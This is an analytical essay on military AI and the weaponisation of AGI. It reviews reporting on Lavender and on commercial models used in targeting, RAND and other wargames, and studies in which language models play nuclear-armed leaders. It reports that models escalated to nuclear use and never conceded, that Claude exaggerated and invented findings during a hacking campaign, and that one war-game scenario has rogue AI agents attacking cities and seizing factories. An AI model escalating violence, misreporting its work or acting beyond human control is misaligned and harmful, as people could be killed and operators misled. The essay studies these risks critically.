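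In 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that an Israeli system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. His anonymous sources said that officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a target before approving a strike, although they knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. If that rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people were wrongly marked. The Israeli military denied that it used AI to identify terrorists and described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

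The Associated Press later found that Israel's military was also using commercial models. In March 2024 it used AI services from Microsoft and OpenAI nearly 200 times as much as before the Hamas attack of October 2023. The military used Microsoft's cloud to transcribe and translate intercepted conversations, and could then check the results against its own targeting systems. A mistranslated phrase may therefore put someone on a list of targets. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli intelligence unit over mass surveillance of Palestinians. Microsoft could do this because the data was on its own servers.

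China has not fought a major war since 1979, so nobody can observe its military AI in comparable conditions. The best field evidence involves an American model. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it believed were backed by the Chinese state had used its model Claude in a spying campaign against about 30 organisations. It estimated that Claude had done 80–90% of the work, and said the hackers had broken into a small number of the targets. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, so the hackers had to check its work. Outside researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little technical detail to verify this account. If it is accurate, the targets were real organisations with their own defences, unlike the AISI network.

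### How much of the advantage comes from AI

The quick adoption of Claude and the million users of GenAI.mil show that armed forces want these models and can install them easily, but show much less about how much the models change the outcome of a war.

It is hard to tell how much AI helped in the Iran campaign because the United States would have outmatched Iran without it. The United States had far more aircraft, missiles and money, and it struck targets at a rapid pace in 1991 and 2003 with much older computers. Estimating what Maven added would require a similar campaign without Maven, and there isn't one. The number of targets struck is a poor measure of Maven's contribution, since planners who find targets ten times as fast gain little if they have the same number of missiles.

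Iran also has no nuclear weapons, so the war did not test whether AI can find a nuclear power's submarines or disable its command system. An American president could order the attack without risking an Iranian nuclear strike on an American city, so the campaign is weak evidence of how the United States would behave towards Russia or China if it had a better AI model than theirs.

The lack of a quick victory is only limited evidence against the strategic argument for superintelligence. Aschenbrenner's prediction is about systems that invent weapons decades ahead of an opponent's, whereas Claude helped choose targets for existing missiles. Even if a system invented better weapons, the arms industry would still have to make them, and on GAO's evidence it cannot keep up with demand for today's munitions.

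## What war games, exercises and expert surveys show

No government is known to have AGI, so some researchers give human players a scenario in which one does and record their decisions. These games can suggest how leaders would treat AGI if they believed that they or a rival had it. Other researchers let language models make the decisions, which can suggest how the models would behave if given authority. Neither kind of game is evidence of what AGI could do.

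### RAND's "Day After" exercises

RAND has run a long series of exercises about the first days of an AGI crisis. Players take the roles of the cabinet members and other senior officials on the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, which advises the president. Ten to 16 people meet for two hours without preparation, and a facilitator plays the national security adviser. An expert briefs them on a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future, and they discuss what the president should do. In the second turn the crisis develops, usually for the worse, and they reconsider.

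Rich Girven of RAND counted 52 game sessions held over about a year, covering nine scenarios, with roughly 13 players a session and more than 1,400 player hours in total. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the number of sessions in the hundreds.

The Two Moonshots scenario bears directly on whether a government would take over a civilian AGI project. Players first learn that the Chinese Communist Party has approved a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company says it has already reached AGI and asks for direct government support. Predd and colleagues report that over six sessions, players often wanted to help American laboratories with investment and looser energy rules. They also considered giving the laboratories access to sensitive or even classified data, and wanted a framework for working with the companies as the technology became more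 powerful.

RAND's main takeaways do not include seizing the company or putting its model into weapons. The players leaned more towards protecting and subsidising the laboratory, though a company that trains its models on classified data is already more closely tied to the state. Six sessions are too few to rule out a takeover. Even if all six groups had rejected one, the share of similar groups that would choose it could be as high as 39% at the 95% confidence level.

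Players who worried most about falling behind China wanted to slow China down or speed America up, while those who worried most about safety were willing to give up some of the lead for an understanding with Beijing. RAND found that players who believed in a first-mover advantage tended to give more aggressive advice, and that carrying out this advice would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. But the researchers did not assign these beliefs at random, so the belief may not have caused the advice. Hawkish players may have been readier to believe in a first-mover advantage.

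A second scenario, Robot Insurgency, is about an AI that arms itself. A cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and utilities kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and the players don't know who is responsible. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) found that the players' preferred response depended almost entirely on whom they suspected.

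| Suspected attacker | Response the players favoured |
|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move to pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition, preferably including China |
| An AI that nobody controls | Cooperate quickly with China to lock down networks |

The American government could not mobilise against China in the Taiwan Strait and expect China's help with American networks in the same week. If it guessed wrong in the first few days, it could start a war with the country whose help it needed most.

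In the second turn, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were taking over factories. All four groups wanted to strike back, and their ideas ranged from cutting off an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Some players in every group also argued that only AI could defend against such attacks, and they wanted a plan to keep developing it throughout the crisis. If real officials reasoned the same way, governments would have a new reason to adopt military AI once an AI had armed itself.

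Of the 50 players, 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere, 15 of them junior. Seven were current or former principals, and ten were current or former government staff. One session had nobody who had served as a principal and only one current or former staff member. The results are therefore better evidence of how Washington's policy analysts think about AGI than of what a cabinet would do.

RAND's format also has no opposing players. Everyone advises the American president, and the designers decide what China and the rogue agents do next. This makes the exercises useful for finding gaps in American plans, but the players never see a rival respond to their choices. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes a third scenario, run ten times with 119 participants, in which several states and other groups race to acquire biological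 weapons designed with AI. The players asked above all for better biological surveillance and early warning. The designers scripted the race, so it is not evidence that states would start one.

Three European exercises involved people closer to the actual decision-makers. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, used the same method with 15 to 20 senior officials each in Germany, the Netherlands and France. But their scenario was about criminals misusing a government-backed model for cyberattacks, so we can learn little from it about how those governments would treat AGI.

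Girven says RAND's aim is preparedness, not prediction. That fairly describes what the method can do, and it is a reason not to cite these exercises as forecasts.

### Games with a player on the other side

*Intelligence Rising* is a role-playing game in which teams play governments and companies, such as the United States, China, Microsoft and Baidu, trying to build "radically transformative AI". Because the teams respond to each other, a race can develop without the designers scripting every move. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) collects three facilitators' impressions from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024.

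According to the facilitators, companies usually lined up behind their own governments, and the losing side often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its AI, as in the preventive attack that theorists discuss. Teams sometimes used hard power earlier too, mostly over Taiwan. The theft of other teams' model weights or algorithms was among the most common events. Several teams often reached the goal at about the same time, so the games frequently ended without the single dominant power that the strategic argument predicts.

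The games also included something like a government takeover of a civilian project. Rivals who cooperated usually did so because a government had stepped in. Chinese teams found it easier to nationalise their companies, while American teams tended to form partnerships with theirs. American companies and leaders often argued about using AI in autonomous weapons but reached agreement in exchange for policies or resources. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon began in much the same way but went to court.

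It is unclear how often the losing side attacked. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say races "often" end this way, while Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) says governments "sometimes" resort to force. The findings rest on the facilitators' memories, and people remember wars better than negotiations. The facilitators also designed the game partly to make players aware of catastrophic risks, and they say running it made them more worried about an AI race leading to war.

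Another reason games are biased towards violence is that they end. A team that bombs a rival's data centres in the last turn doesn't face the years of retaliation, lost trade and angry allies that a real government would. If players ignore everything that would happen after the game, an attack with even a 5% chance of winning is better than certain defeat.

The AI Futures Project drew on about 25 tabletop exercises when it wrote *AI 2027*. In the published scenario, China brings its AI research under central control and steals the weights of a leading American model. Because the scenario is a single story written by forecasters, readers cannot tell from it how many of the exercises went the same way.

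Canada's government took a less competitive approach. On 26 March 2025, its Privy Council Office and the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a think tank, invited about 30 security officials, AI researchers and company representatives to a day of discussion in Ottawa. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, describes the five futures for 2030 that the group considered. In the first, several powers each control a superintelligence, which risks "hyperwar". In another, a single power controls one, which risks global tyranny. The other three are a stall in progress, advanced AI that falls short of AGI, and a superintelligence that nobody controls.

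The workshop's recommendations included arms-control agreements between the leading AI powers, limits on AI in important military decisions, and protocols to make sabotage and retaliation more predictable. These protocols resemble the agreed ladder of sabotage in *Superintelligence Strategy*. The organisers chose the five futures to draw attention to neglected risks, not because they thought all of them were likely, and no one played a rival power. The workshop therefore shows that security officials can take the weaponisation of superintelligence seriously when asked to, but it does not test what they would do about it.

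### Language models in place of leaders

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues, reports the best-known early experiment with language models in command. The researchers created eight fictional nations and had a copy of the same model run each one for 14 turns. The models could negotiate, trade, build up their forces, invade or use nuclear weapons. The researchers repeated the experiment with five models and three opening situations, one of them peaceful.

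Most of the models escalated, and some began arms races that in rare cases ended in nuclear use. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) notes that the escalations were sudden and followed no reliable pattern. GPT-4-Base, which OpenAI had not trained to follow instructions or avoid harm, was the most violent. This suggests that such training can reduce the danger, but also that an army might increase it by removing the training to stop a model refusing orders.

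The Rivera study had no human players for comparison. *Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Max Lamparth and colleagues, gave 214 national security experts and a set of language models the same fictional crisis between the United States and China, with no nuclear options. The models agreed with the experts on many broad choices but differed on particular actions, and their answers changed with details of the scenario.

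Later writers describe this result differently. MINT Lab emphasises that the models resembled the experts in aggregate, while Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, says they were significantly more aggressive. The original study supports the more cautious claim that models *can* be more aggressive, depending on the model and its instructions.

Lamparth and colleagues also found that describing the simulated players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. Human players with such different temperaments would surely have argued. An army that used these models to rehearse a crisis might therefore face many simulated opponents that were all very similar.

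### Kenneth Payne's nuclear crises

Payne, a strategist at King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear superpowers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The actions ranged from complete surrender to full-scale nuclear war.

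In all 21 games at least one side made nuclear signals, and in 95% both did. These signals were alerts, posturing and demonstrations, so 95% is not a rate of nuclear use. Payne reports separately how often each model went further. Each played 14 sides in all, counting both sides of the game against itself, and his percentages correspond to these numbers:

| Highest levels reached, out of 14 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
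|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling | 14 | 14 | 13 |
| Use of tactical nuclear weapons | 12 | 11 | 9 |
| Threat of a strategic nuclear strike | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| Full-scale nuclear war | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Gemini was the only model to choose full-scale nuclear war, on the fourth turn of a scenario about fear of a first strike. GPT-5.2 reached full-scale war twice, but both times through a rule that occasionally replaced a player's action with a more extreme one, to represent accidents and unauthorised acts. In one case, it had ordered several tactical strikes that it described as strictly limited to military targets. That order was already more violent than anything a nuclear power has done since 1945.

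GPT-5.2's behaviour depended heavily on whether a game had a deadline. In games without one, it used tactical nuclear weapons once in six appearances and lost all four games against the other models. In games with a deadline, it used them in every appearance and won 75% of its games. A tester who had seen only the open-ended games would have judged it the most restrained of the three models. But the deadlines came with different stories, and Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the story.

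None of the models chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when losing, and the mildest action any of them took was to return to the starting position. When one side took a nuclear action, the other reduced its level of violence only 25% of the time. Payne calls this remarkable and somewhat alarming, and suggests that the models may treat every concession as ruinous to their reputation.

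The rules offer a simpler explanation for some of this. Every game had a winner, and territory counted towards victory, so a concession made losing more likely. Deaths did not count, so players had much less reason to stop than a real leader would. A real leader can lose an island and remain in office, and would regard a nuclear exchange over the island as a disaster whoever ended up with it.

The prompts may also have encouraged the models to play a part. Payne gave the leaders personalities, and one state's leader was unpredictable. Gemini boasted of its unpredictability when it played this leader and wrote, "I know when I am performing for the cameras." Claude, in the same role, referred to its own "unpredictable reputation". Language models are trained on many thrillers and books on nuclear strategy, and a model that recognises the genre may produce the drama typical of it.

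That objection is less reassuring than it sounds, because a model in a real command post would also receive a written description of a crisis, perhaps with instructions to be resolute, and might be unable to tell that the crisis was real. If models treat crises as fiction, that is a reason not to put them in charge of a real one.

The study is also limited by its small number of games. Gemini chose full-scale nuclear war in one of its 14 appearances, or 7%. Even if all 14 were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.2% to 34%. The makers of all three models have also since released newer ones. The study is good evidence that capable, safety-trained models will sometimes use nuclear weapons in a game, but its rates should not be applied to other models or to real crises.

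### Repeating the question 380,000 times

Jensen and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and Scale AI, used written scenarios instead of a war game to get a larger sample. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 short scenarios about nuclear policy. The team varied which country was deciding and sometimes added sentences about the danger, which produced 9,514 prompts. Each of eight models from American and Chinese developers answered every prompt five times, giving about 380,000 responses.

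In the scenarios about escalation, each model had five options: no escalation, a conventional threat, a conventional attack, a nuclear threat or a nuclear attack. The share of nuclear choices ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. A model that picked at random would have chosen a nuclear option 40% of the time. Most of the nuclear choices were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most likely to choose a nuclear attack, at 1.9%, and also the most likely to choose no escalation, at 58%.

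These numbers look much lower than Payne's, but they measure something different. Payne counted whether a model used a nuclear weapon at any point in a game, and a long game offers many chances. If a model had a 2% chance of using one on each turn, independently of the other turns, it would do so in about a third of 20-turn games (1 − 0.98²⁰). A low rate per decision can therefore become a high rate per crisis if an army consults the model every few hours.

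The answers were also unstable. Five runs of the same escalation prompt all agreed only 43% of the time. Three of the models chose nuclear options more often when the prompt also said that the state's survival was at stake and raised a nuclear strike as a possible response. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when the country in question was North Korea, although the rest of the scenario was the same.

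Jensen and colleagues point out that different countries may reasonably act differently, and their study's design cannot show whether the models were right. But an officer who asked a model for advice might get a different answer by asking again or by describing the same crisis in more frightening words, and would have to know this to give the advice less weight.

No government has announced a plan to give such models control of nuclear weapons. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The more realistic risk is that a model helps write the assessments and options given to the people making those decisions, and leaves out the option of backing down.

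### What surveys ask

No large published survey appears to have asked AI researchers, security officials or the public how likely a government is to weaponise AGI. Existing surveys ask about related matters, such as how worried people are or whether they approve of autonomous weapons.

In Katja Grace's 2023 survey, AI researchers rated how much concern various dangers deserved over the next 30 years. For AI that lets dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses, 73% answered "substantial" or "extreme". Another item described a powerful AI with badly set goals causing a catastrophe, for example by developing and using powerful weapons, but no item covered a government using AGI in war. The ratings also don't measure probability, since someone may be extremely concerned about an event they think has a 5% chance of happening.

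Other surveys asked AI researchers about military work. Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 machine-learning researchers in autumn 2019. Most opposed fellow researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, but they objected much less to work on military logistics. In a smaller survey of 160 American AI professionals from the same period, Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found that 38% felt positive about working on Pentagon-funded projects, 39% were neutral and 24% felt negative. Both surveys predate ChatGPT and the AI laboratories' Pentagon contracts, so researchers' opinions may have changed since. Surveys of security officials seem to be even rarer.

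Surveys of the public have mostly been about "killer robots". In late 2020 the polling company Ipsos asked nearly 19,000 adults in 28 countries how they felt about using lethal autonomous weapons in war, after explaining that such weapons would select and attack targets without human intervention. Ipsos found that 62% were opposed and 21% were in favour. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots commissioned the poll, though the question was worded fairly neutrally.

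That opposition may not last if people see a threat. In survey experiments with American adults published in 2016, the political scientist Michael Horowitz found that support for developing autonomous weapons rose significantly when people heard that other countries or armed groups were developing them. Ipsos did not mention a rival, and rivalry is the main reason strategists give for expecting governments to weaponise AGI. A poll about AGI that did not mention a rival would probably overstate how much the public would oppose weaponisation in an actual race.
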